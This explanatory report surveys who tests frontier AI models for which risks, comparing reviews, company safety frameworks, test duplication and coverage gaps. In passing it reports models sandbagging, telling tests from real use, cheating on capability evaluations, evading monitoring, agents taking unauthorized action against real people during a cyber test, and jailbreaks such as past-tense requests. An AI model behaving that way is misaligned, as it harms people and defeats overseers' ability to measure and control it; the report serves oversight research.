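The table covers only what is public.

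| Tester | Domains | Developers covered | Degree of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyberattack; chemical and biological risk; criminal misuse; safeguards; alignment and control; autonomy; human influence | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot; others among its 30-plus systems unknown | Partial: some results by model, others only as trends |
| CAISI | Cyberattack; biological and chemical risk; security and censorship in foreign models | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, OpenAI; completed tests for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI unknown | Reports on Chinese models; few results for named American ones |
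| International network | Harmful answers across languages; information leakage and fraud; cyberattack | Meta, Mistral and Google in the first two exercises; third exercise unknown | Detailed methods; results anonymous after the first exercise |
| METR (*Frontier Risk Report*) | Rogue deployment of internal agents | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI; any that withdrew unknown | Public report with redactions; no ranking of companies |
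| Apollo Research (GLM-5.3) | Scheming and misalignment | Z.ai | Findings public |
| Gray Swan (Frontier Hazard Tracker) | Cheating by agents | Several, including xAI | Scores public |

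## What reviews of the literature and of company policies can show

Several groups have surveyed AI testing without starting from individual tests. Some reviewed the scientific literature or the available test methods, and others read the policies in which companies promise to manage risks. Their reviews are broad, but they rarely show who tested which model.

### The International AI Safety Report

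*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews what scientists know about the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the series, and this second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and leads its writing team of more than 30 people. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of an advisory panel. The countries include China but not the United States.

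The writers drew on evidence published before December 2025 and ran no tests of their own. They sent early drafts to specialists. The panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then commented on a full draft. The writers had the final say over the text, which makes no policy recommendations. Some organizations in the coverage maps also took part. UK AISI provided part of the secretariat, an Apollo Research employee was in the writing group, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers.

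Eight risks each have a section: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and effects on human autonomy (people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them). The Safety Index has no column for four of these: criminal content, reliability, jobs and autonomy. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which removed three of the seven social impacts that Reuel and colleagues mapped.

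The report records what researchers know about each risk, not who tests for it. For example, it describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. To map which developers ran which tests, a reader would have to follow the references to the companies' own documents.

Bengio and colleagues also list gaps in the evidence on each risk, but these differ from the empty cells in a coverage map. They find little data on which occupations are adopting AI, particularly outside the United States, and few long-term studies of the effects on users of AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for emotional contact. Testing a model before release wouldn't fill either gap, because the missing evidence is about people and workplaces.

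The reviews comment on the lack of information about testing. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for emerging risks and how well safeguards work. Developers know what went wrong during training and how their models performed in internal tests, but often have commercial reasons not to share this information.

### The evaluation gap

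Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and its usefulness or danger in practice. This differs from a gap in a coverage map, since five organizations could test a model for the same risk and still leave an evaluation gap.

One cause is that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are supposed to. A model can often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score. It can also do worse in a test than it would elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

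Even a sound benchmark may fail to predict what happens when people use the model. After researchers in one study trained models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also can't anticipate every way a model might fail. In another study, researchers got past safeguards just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

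The report discusses outside testers in fairly general terms. It describes audits and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and explains that outside red teams can notice things that insiders miss but often have limited access. The results also depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of rounds of attacks and the tools the model can use, so a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

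Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who argue that third-party audits could offset some weaknesses of voluntary self-governance. But they don't list the organizations that do this work or compare how much each does, so their report could help a funder argue for more outside testing but not choose which team to fund.

### Later developments

The report's evidence was already out of date by the summer. Its examples of language models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Safety Index for June 2026 assessed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The February edition still seems to be the latest, since *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, cites it with an access date of 21 October.

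With the journalist Maria Ressa, Bengio also co-chairs a newer review by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, covers seven domains, including environmental effects, human rights, child safety and security. It therefore covers some subjects that the February report left to others, but its domains are areas of knowledge rather than lists of models or testers.

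### Two reviews of test methods

Other reviews count the tests that researchers have built. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, sorted more than 200 safety evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI systems. All 16 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and they released their data so that others could use it. They found three gaps:

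- **Modality:** few evaluations covered anything other than text, such as images, audio or video.
- **Risk coverage:** several ethical and social risks had no evaluations at all.
- **Context:** most evaluations looked only at the model and ignored the circumstances in which people use it.

The context gap matters because the same output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A list of drug interactions may help a nurse but endanger someone who plans to hurt themselves. A test that scores only the text of the answer can't distinguish these two cases.

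These findings are dated, since both the models and the tests have changed a great deal since October 2024. In the more recent *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how aware researchers are of the risk each one covers and how well they understand it.

| Category | Meaning | Benchmarks | Example |
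|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Risks that researchers have verified and already monitor | 170 (81%) | A fixed set of prompts for getting past safeguards |
| Known unknowns | Risks that researchers expect but don't fully understand | 33 (16%) | Software that keeps changing its prompts to find new attacks |
| Unknown knowns | Documented problems that safety tests seldom include | 5 (2%) | Failures on data unlike the training data |
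| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 (1%) | Herding among several interacting models |

The imbalance in risk coverage is still large, although Yu and colleagues measured it differently from Rauh and colleagues. Rauh and colleagues asked which social and ethical risks had no evaluation. Yu and colleagues asked whether a benchmark could reveal anything its designers did not already expect, and four out of five mostly could not. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) had an explicit statement of which risks they cover or miss. Without one, a user could mistake a good score on a narrow benchmark for evidence of overall safety.

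The 81% figure is good evidence about the tools that researchers publish, but it probably makes testing as a whole look more rigid than it is. A benchmark has to be standardized so that people can compare models, and it is easier to standardize a test for a known problem. Specialists who spend a week attacking a model can follow up whatever they find, but their work may never become a benchmark.

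Yu and colleagues also found that benchmarks often measure a substitute for harm, such as how often a model refuses a request. This problem is similar to the context gap, and it means that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

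Readers can infer little about risk from a pass rate unless they also know how often people make dangerous requests. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer to 5% of the dangerous prompts in a benchmark. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous on the first service and one in 10,000 on the second, the first will give about 50 harmful answers per million prompts and the second about five. Yu and colleagues make a similar calculation and find that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose once deployed.

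Their categories don't show whether the modality gap has narrowed. Newer tests such as UK AISI's RealityTest include speech, but one example is not enough to establish a trend.

Both reviews count a test once however many organizations use it, so neither maps which organizations test which risks. A review of benchmarks would list the hacking benchmark Cybench once, even though three companies in the Safety Index have used it. The entry would be the same if nobody had run Cybench for a year.

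### What twelve companies promise to test

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will identify and manage severe risks from its most advanced models. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and others joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

The frameworks can be used to map which risks companies have promised to address. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the dangers each framework covers, and the table groups the frameworks by risk.

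| Risk | Frameworks that name it | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattack | 11 | All except Naver |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomy | 5 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |

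The counts depend partly on how readers interpret each company's policy, even when it is a short public document. For example, Cohere appears under cyberattack because its framework covers malware. In a similar list, Bengio and colleagues say G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, covers autonomous operation and advanced manipulation, while METR lists only biological threats and cyberattack for G42.

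Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the same twelve companies' frameworks in much more detail. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision from its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

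Nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four risk domains, and most don't explain why they chose those and left out others. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as whether it is plausible, severe and measurable, but don't show how the excluded risks fail to meet them. Cohere says it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them too immature, which gives outsiders a reason they can dispute.

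Almost every company scored 0% on identifying new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming might reveal unfamiliar risks, and NVIDIA mentions testing for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process designed to find them. Yu and colleagues found a similar shortage of exploratory benchmarks. If company policies and published benchmarks both concentrate on familiar risks, a new one is more likely to be discovered by accident.

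The scores cover only what companies say in their frameworks, though. Stelling and colleagues deliberately ignored system cards and research papers. For example, they would not give Anthropic credit for the open-ended red-teaming it described in 2022 unless its current framework also included it, because the company might have stopped doing it. A score of 0% therefore means that a company's framework doesn't promise to look for new risks, though the company may be looking anyway.

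The scores also depend on the standard SaferAI chose. Its researchers helped develop the risk management approach behind the criteria, and they describe it as an aspiration that companies could not reach today. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it scored G42 generously.

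### Promise and practice at xAI

xAI shows how far a framework can be from what a company does. Its framework covers malicious use, including biological and cyber weapons, and loss of control. Stelling and colleagues gave it 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google DeepMind and above the median of 16%, and it was one of only two that set out concrete threat scenarios or the steps that could lead to harm.

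xAI had also committed to sharing the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of the framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4's results in hacking tests were above the draft's limits. Anyone who had used the framework to predict what would become public would have been wrong about the company's most important model that summer.

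By November 2025 xAI's record had improved. Its model card for Grok 4.1 reported tests that roughly match the framework's two categories. But the framework still leaves the company a lot of freedom. METR quotes a passage describing thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", so xAI can decline to use such a procedure without violating the framework.

The law could make these promises more reliable. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

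Other companies test for more risks than they promise to. In the Safety Index, the five developers with known tests had 22 tested cells. METR's list of promises covers 16 of them, if xAI's "loss of control" counts as scheming and misalignment. The other six are Anthropic's tests for misalignment and manipulation, OpenAI's for misalignment, Meta's for AI research and misalignment, and xAI's for manipulation. A map based only on the frameworks would have missed these six, which are more than a quarter of the tested cells.

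That comparison is rough because the frameworks date from December 2025 or earlier and most of the tests came later. Anthropic, for example, replaced its policy in February 2026. Still, a risk's absence from a framework clearly doesn't mean that the company doesn't test for it.

The four developers with no tested cells in the Safety Index hadn't published frameworks either. At the Seoul summit, Mistral and Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) had promised to publish one, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had not. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give one to the EU's AI Office. The lack of published frameworks from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba is further evidence that outsiders know very little about how these companies assess risk.

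### Duplication and gaps

Manipulation illustrates how these reviews fit together. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI-generated content for manipulation is not yet widespread, but that in experiments such content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, which is a reason to test for manipulation. A review of methods can help a tester find out whether a suitable evaluation exists. According to METR's list, only two of twelve companies have named manipulation in their frameworks. None of these reviews shows whether anyone has tested Mistral Large 3 for manipulation.

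Reviews of methods can, however, find gaps that a coverage map would misrepresent. If nobody has built a test for a risk, every cell in that column will be empty, and a funder might ask several evaluators to start testing when the money would be better spent on developing a method first. Literature reviews are useful even earlier, for deciding which risks deserve a column. For instance, Bengio and colleagues point out that safety frameworks give less attention to non-consensual intimate imagery, a well-documented harm.

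Duplication is much harder to learn about from any of these sources. Eleven frameworks name biological or chemical weapons, but each company promises to assess its own models, so similar tests at OpenAI and Meta wouldn't necessarily be redundant. Many of the 170 benchmarks for known risks may measure nearly the same thing. They may also differ in language, difficulty or type of attack, and many may rarely be used. None of these sources shows which organizations ran the same test on the same model.

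## When repeated testing is useful and when it is waste

OpenAI, Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI all tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability before OpenAI released it. A coverage map would list all four in the same cell, and a funder might ask whether three of the tests were a waste. The funder couldn't tell from the map, because the four testers may have used different methods or different versions of the model.

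### What has to match

A second test duplicates an earlier one only if it matches in all of these respects:

- The testers had the same version of the model. Developers often hand over a checkpoint, which is a copy saved at some point during training. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, and planned to repeat its tests on the released one. UK AISI received a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview after it had published its first results.
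- They tested for the same threat. Helping a novice fix a failed experiment and helping an expert design a new pathogen are both biological risks, but they need different tests.
- They used the same method, including the same edition of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in an early run of Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark and 34 of 226 in a later edition.
- They had the same access. A tester whose copy of the model rarely refuses can see abilities that a customer can't.
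- They wanted to answer the same question. One tester may ask whether a model is dangerous, and another whether the developer reported its own score correctly.

An exact rerun of a developer's test is a good way to check whether the developer applied its method properly, but it does little to reveal dangers that the method can't detect. The Frontier Model Forum treats these as separate jobs for outside assessors and adds a third, supplying staff or expertise that the developer lacks.

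A second test isn't necessarily useful just because it differs from the first. For example, a second set of hacking challenges adds little if the model solves nearly all of both sets.

Readers often can't tell whether two tests match. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a reporting checklist. The checklist items include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities. None of the three reports described those techniques in full, although the reports were among the most detailed that developers had published at the time.

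### How much another test adds

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and each test has a probability p of finding it. One test misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. If the tests' errors are independent, k tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one test has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, two have a 75% chance and three have 87.5%, so each extra test adds half as much as the one before.

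Tests that share a blind spot do worse. Let c be the probability that none of the tests can reveal the flaw, perhaps because they all rely on the same questions. Otherwise, each test finds it with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

(1 − c)(1 − (1 − q)^k).

With c = 0.2 and q = 0.625, a single test still has a 50% chance, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. But three tests have only about a 76% chance, and adding more can't raise it above 80%.

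| Number of tests | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 76% |
| 4 | 94% | 78% |

A different method is therefore more useful than another test of the same kind. After two tests with the shared blind spot, there is a 31% chance that the flaw is still hidden. A third test of the same kind would lower that to 24%, whereas a test that also has a 50% chance of finding the flaw but does not share the blind spot would lower it to 16%.

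The formulas also show how far to trust a series of clean results. Suppose that before any testing, the estimated chance that the model has the flaw is 20%, and that the tests never raise false alarms. One clean result lowers the chance to 11%. Three clean results lower it to 3% if the tests are independent, but only to about 6% if they share the blind spot. Treating related tests as independent would therefore understate the remaining chance of a flaw by about half.

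These probabilities are invented. Real testers rarely know how often their tests miss something, because they would have to know about flaws nobody has found. But some evidence suggests that their tests share weaknesses. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, noted that the British and American institutes had used LAB-Bench (a biology benchmark), Cybench and tasks from METR in their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. An error in one of those benchmarks could affect several organizations' results. Shared funders, or one evaluator working for several developers, could have a similar effect.

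Tests can also share a weakness that makes models look too capable. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's capability evaluations, for example by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it. METR detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it didn't trust its estimate of the length of software tasks the model could complete. Another tester with a similar setup would have the same problem.

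Reading the transcripts helps catch cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports UK AISI's claim that no cheating has yet escaped the manual review behind its published results. That claim is hard to verify, since undetected cheating would go unreported, and the institute warns that manual review may not keep up with more capable models.

### Six tests and three domains

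In this invented example, a funder can pay for six independent tests across three equally important domains. Each domain has one flaw, and each test has a 50% chance of finding the flaw in its domain.

If the funder splits six tests 4, 2 and 0 across the three domains, the chances of finding the flaw in each are 0.9375, 0.75 and 0, so the tests find 1.69 flaws on average. An even split finds 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. The third and fourth tests in the first domain together add about 0.19 flaws, while the same two tests would add 0.75 in the untested domain.

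This can reverse when flaws in some domains matter more than flaws in others. The 4, 2, 0 split beats the even split when a flaw in the first domain is more than four times as important as a flaw in the third, because 0.75 is four times 0.1875. The table gives each split's expected score when a flaw in the first domain counts five times as much as a flaw in either of the others.

| Split | All equally important | First domain five times as important |
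|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 1.69 | 5.44 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 1.94 | 5.69 |

Even then, 4, 1, 1 does better than 4, 2, 0, because the first test in an untested domain adds more than the second test in an equally important one. For 4, 2, 0 to be the best split, the first domain would have to be at least eight times as important as the third, and the second at least twice as important as the third. A domain's importance can justify many repeated tests there, but leaving another domain untested makes sense only when priorities are very uneven.

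A lack of good tests can more easily justify leaving the third domain untested. If no method works there, the even split finds 1.5 flaws on average, fewer than the 4, 2, 0 split. But if all domains are equally important, the even split is better once a test in the third domain has about a 10% chance of finding the flaw.

### Hacking tests of GPT-5.5 and its successors

The four testers' results for GPT-5.5 all come from OpenAI's system card.

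| Tester | Access | Main tests | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developer's own | Hacking challenges; 15 simulated networks; search for flaws in well-protected software | Passed 14 of 15 networks; no complete working attack on the protected software |
| Irregular | Not described | Short challenges on single skills; 11 longer scenarios | Solved every short challenge and 7 of 11 scenarios |
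| CAISI | Launch version and one with fewer refusals | Hacking challenges; finding software flaws; experts working with the model | Better than earlier GPT models on the tests; marginal gain in the experts' sessions |
| UK AISI | Launch version and one with fewer refusals | Short tasks; simulated networks | Solved 90.5% of expert-level tasks within five attempts; completed a 32-step network in 1 of 10 attempts |

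The testers examined the same model for the same broad threat, but their tasks mostly differed. Some of CAISI's hacking challenges may have overlapped with OpenAI's, which were public, but the card doesn't identify CAISI's. OpenAI alone was assessing whether GPT-5.5 had reached the Critical level in its risk framework.

All four found GPT-5.5 better at hacking than earlier OpenAI models, but the size of the gain they found varied. On Irregular's longer scenarios, the average success rate rose from 9% for GPT-5.4 to 26% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's experts saw only a marginal gain, but they compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.3-Codex, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

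Scoring rules can also create an apparent disagreement. OpenAI's score of 14 out of 15 counts networks, while UK AISI's 1 out of 10 counts attempts at a single network. OpenAI counted a network as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials, and UK AISI's network would also pass under a similar rule.

UK AISI's result also shows that a test can easily miss something a model can do. If the model's true success rate is 10% per attempt, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 35% chance of never seeing it succeed. More attempts by the same team would usually reduce that risk more cheaply than bringing in a second team.

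The outside testers disagreed more about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI covered in a later card. Irregular judged it about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 or slightly better. It averaged 28% on Irregular's longer scenarios, about three points above GPT-5.5. UK AISI found a larger improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the 32-step network in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 (the earlier card reported 1 of 10 for GPT-5.5). If the two models were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 7% of the time, so the result suggests a jump but is not conclusive. Irregular's results alone would have given little reason to suspect one.

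OpenAI found something in GPT-6 Astra that an outside tester didn't. Its security experts had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, both well protected. They gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints. The model took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the kernel's protections within 12 hours.

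Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges and found previously unknown flaws in database software and mobile devices, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. Irregular tested it without public internet access. "Hardened" may also have a slightly different meaning in the two sets of tests. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on attacks against hardened systems, so Irregular's results alone would have given the company a weaker case for rating Astra Critical.

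OpenAI's tests of Astra's safeguards followed a similar pattern. Its internal teams found new jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards), which OpenAI then took steps to block. Four private organizations found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The internal teams could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, while the outside testers had more limited access, which included being told which requests the safeguards had blocked. The outside testers may also have started after OpenAI had fixed some weaknesses. When an independent tester with less access finds nothing, the result is therefore only a weak check on the developer's own search.

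### Biology tests of GPT-5.5 and its successors

OpenAI, SecureBio and CAISI all tested GPT-5.5 for biological risk. OpenAI mostly tested laboratory problem-solving and biological design. The model scored above the median expert on virology questions but below the expert baseline on fixing published protocols. It almost never picked the one working protein from a set of five.

SecureBio had access to the model from 2 to 9 April, with the biological content filters off. It found that the later of the two checkpoints beat all the human experts' scores on knowledge tests. On ABC-Bench, which tests longer tasks, the model did well but no better than models already on the market. SecureBio also talked to the model at length and found that it usually refused to give detailed practical help with high-risk requests.

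CAISI and its partners in the US government tested whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. They found no broad increase in help over a version of GPT-5 that doesn't refuse requests.

The tests differed in the threat they covered as well as in method, since CAISI concentrated on experts while much of OpenAI's testing concerned basic laboratory skills. The results were broadly consistent. The model knew a great deal, but the practical tests showed no large jump. SecureBio was concerned that the model might help experts with sophisticated planning, and OpenAI's question sets couldn't settle whether it could. The tests were not fully independent, because SecureBio had written OpenAI's virology questions.

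The closest thing to a duplicate is in the later card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI and SecureBio both ran SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must select every correct statement about a laboratory problem and no incorrect ones. OpenAI reported 55.8% if refusals count as wrong answers and 63.1% if they count as right. SecureBio excluded refusals and got 57.8%. Excluding them from OpenAI's results gives about 60%, which is close to SecureBio's score. SecureBio used a pre-release checkpoint, and that or ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference.

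The second run added almost nothing to the search for new dangers, but it was a useful check on OpenAI's figure because an outside organization got nearly the same result. It couldn't reveal a problem with the questions, since both testers used SecureBio's.

An earlier version of the same test shows how a second tester can find something the first missed. In spring 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress in virology. OpenAI had asked the models to choose a single correct answer. SecureBio later ran its preferred, harder version, which requires all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues explain that the easier format may have reached its ceiling and hidden the improvement. OpenAI's early question set also differed slightly from SecureBio's final one. OpenAI had adopted the harder format by the time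 it tested Astra.

When OpenAI and SecureBio both tested for biology risks, the repeated testing changed the conclusion in 2025 and confirmed a number in 2026. A map would have shown them the same way in both years, as two testers in one biology cell.

### The dispute over overlap

Critics of overlap argue that repeating a test uses expert time that could go to risks nobody has examined. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few outside organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that thorough replication takes a lot of time and computing power. Testers also have limited time with a model. UK AISI couldn't complete its tests of how well humans can monitor Astra during longer tasks, so it knew less about whether the model could evade monitoring in practice.

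Access can also disappear, as it did for UK AISI in September 2026. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after an incident, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If a developer admits only a few testers, one whose work repeats another's takes a place that could have gone to someone testing for a different risk.

Some tests are also dangerous to run. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. OpenAI now plans to recommend security controls to outside partners who run higher-risk tests. Every extra tester needs such controls, and repeating a cyber test creates some risk even when it produces no new information.

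Supporters of overlap reply that without it, developers evaluate their own models with little or no independent review. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he wants AI companies to cooperate so that each runs every test that any of them runs. He argues that this would produce a fairly robust set of tests and make models easier to compare.

If each company tested its own models, Mowshowitz's proposal would involve little duplication by the criteria above, because the models would differ. It would also make comparison much easier. But it wouldn't provide an outside check on anyone's results, and if companies dropped their own methods for a common set, they would all miss whatever those methods miss.

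Outsiders can check a developer's self-reported results without repeating its tests, by reviewing its methods and evidence. When cheating made METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable, METR used other test results and incident reports from OpenAI to judge that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. But such a review depends on what the developer shares, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing methods can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. The scoring error in the international network's mathematics exercise came to light because two institutes had run the same problems.

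Outsiders can check a developer's results by rerunning only some of them, which avoids the critics' valid concern that repeating everything would be a poor use of scarce testers. The Forum says assessors more commonly rerun results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Rerunning a random sample would also help, provided the developer didn't know in advance which results would be chosen. Suppose a developer has misreported 3 of its 20 results. An outsider who reruns 5 of the 20 at random has a 60% chance of picking at least one of the three, for a quarter of the work, and can spend the remaining time on methods the developer didn't use.

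## Which risks and developers remain untested

The Safety Index and the social-impact study cover entirely different risks. The Safety Index covers tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. The social-impact study, by Reuel and colleagues, covers bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, environmental cost, financial cost and labour. Together they have twelve categories, so they can't show whether a risk outside those twelve goes untested.

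Emotional dependence on chatbots is one such risk. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google. The suits allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. The institute records such incidents elsewhere in the Safety Index, but none of its five domains covers tests for this danger before release. The institute acknowledges that its safety benchmarks also miss harms such as AI-associated psychosis and the erosion of users' cognitive independence.

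### The MIT AI Risk Repository as a denominator

Identifying the risks that both maps omit requires a broader list to compare them against. One candidate is the AI Risk Repository, a living database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts these risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The table places each of the maps' twelve categories in the domain that fits it best and lists the subdomains left over.

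| Repository domain (subdomains) | Safety Index | Reuel and colleagues | Subdomains in neither map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (3) | none | Bias; sensitive content; unequal performance | none |
| Privacy and security (2) | none | Privacy | Attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation (2) | none | none | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious actors (3) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; manipulation | none | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
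| Human-computer interaction (2) | none | none | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental (6) | none | Environmental cost; financial cost; labour | Devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations (6) | AI research; scheming and misalignment | none | Lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

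The twelve categories fall into 11 of the 24 subdomains, because biological weapons and cyberattack share one. Financial cost fits only loosely under the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and manipulation could also count under fraud and targeted manipulation, so the total could be from 10 to 12.

Competitive dynamics, governance failure and the devaluation of human effort are properties of industries and societies, so no test of a model could cover them. Excluding these three risks leaves 21 subdomains, and the maps cover about half of those.

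A subdomain in the last column may still have been tested. Gray Swan tests whether hidden instructions can hijack OpenAI's models, which belongs under attacks on AI systems. The international network of institutes has tested whether agents help with fraud. Neither map has a column for these tests.

The Repository has gaps too. It draws on published frameworks, so it can't include a risk that nobody has described. Its subdomains are also broad, which can make specific risks hard to spot. For example, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that lose a safety instruction, such as "confirm before acting", when software summarizes a long conversation to save space. Someone matching tests to risks could easily overlook this problem because it would probably fall under lack of robustness.

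The number of covered subdomains is also a poor measure of how much danger remains. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a related project from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, warns that a category's frequency doesn't necessarily reflect its importance, and that the counts depend on where researchers draw the boundaries. In the Repository, for example, environmental harm has its own subdomain, while cyberattacks share one with every kind of weapon.

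### Four kinds of empty cell

A cell may be empty because few organizations test that domain, that developer's models, or any model in that setting. An organization may also have run a test without reporting it. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same cell.

The labour behind AI data is the best-supported example of a largely untested domain. Reuel and colleagues found that only 15 of 186 release reports covered it, and they found little outside reporting on it. The evidence is strong because both searches were large. However, the search for outside papers covered only peer-reviewed work, so it would have missed investigations by newspapers or trade unions.

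Mistral and Alibaba are the clearest examples of developers with little known testing. The Future of Life Institute found no risk evaluation from either company in any domain and no public programme that pays people to find safety flaws, and neither company answered its survey. DeepSeek and Z.ai also published no details, but government institutes have since reported on their models' hacking ability. The Future of Life Institute's findings are good evidence that Mistral and Alibaba publish very little, but they only weakly suggest that the companies test very little. Its summary credits Alibaba with "more transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity than its peers", which is hard to reconcile with its table, where Alibaba's entry for scheming is "Not Mentioned".

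Less prominent developers may get even less attention. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluations concentrate on popular models, leaving whole categories of models under-examined. A map of nine well-known companies can't show how much attention other developers get.

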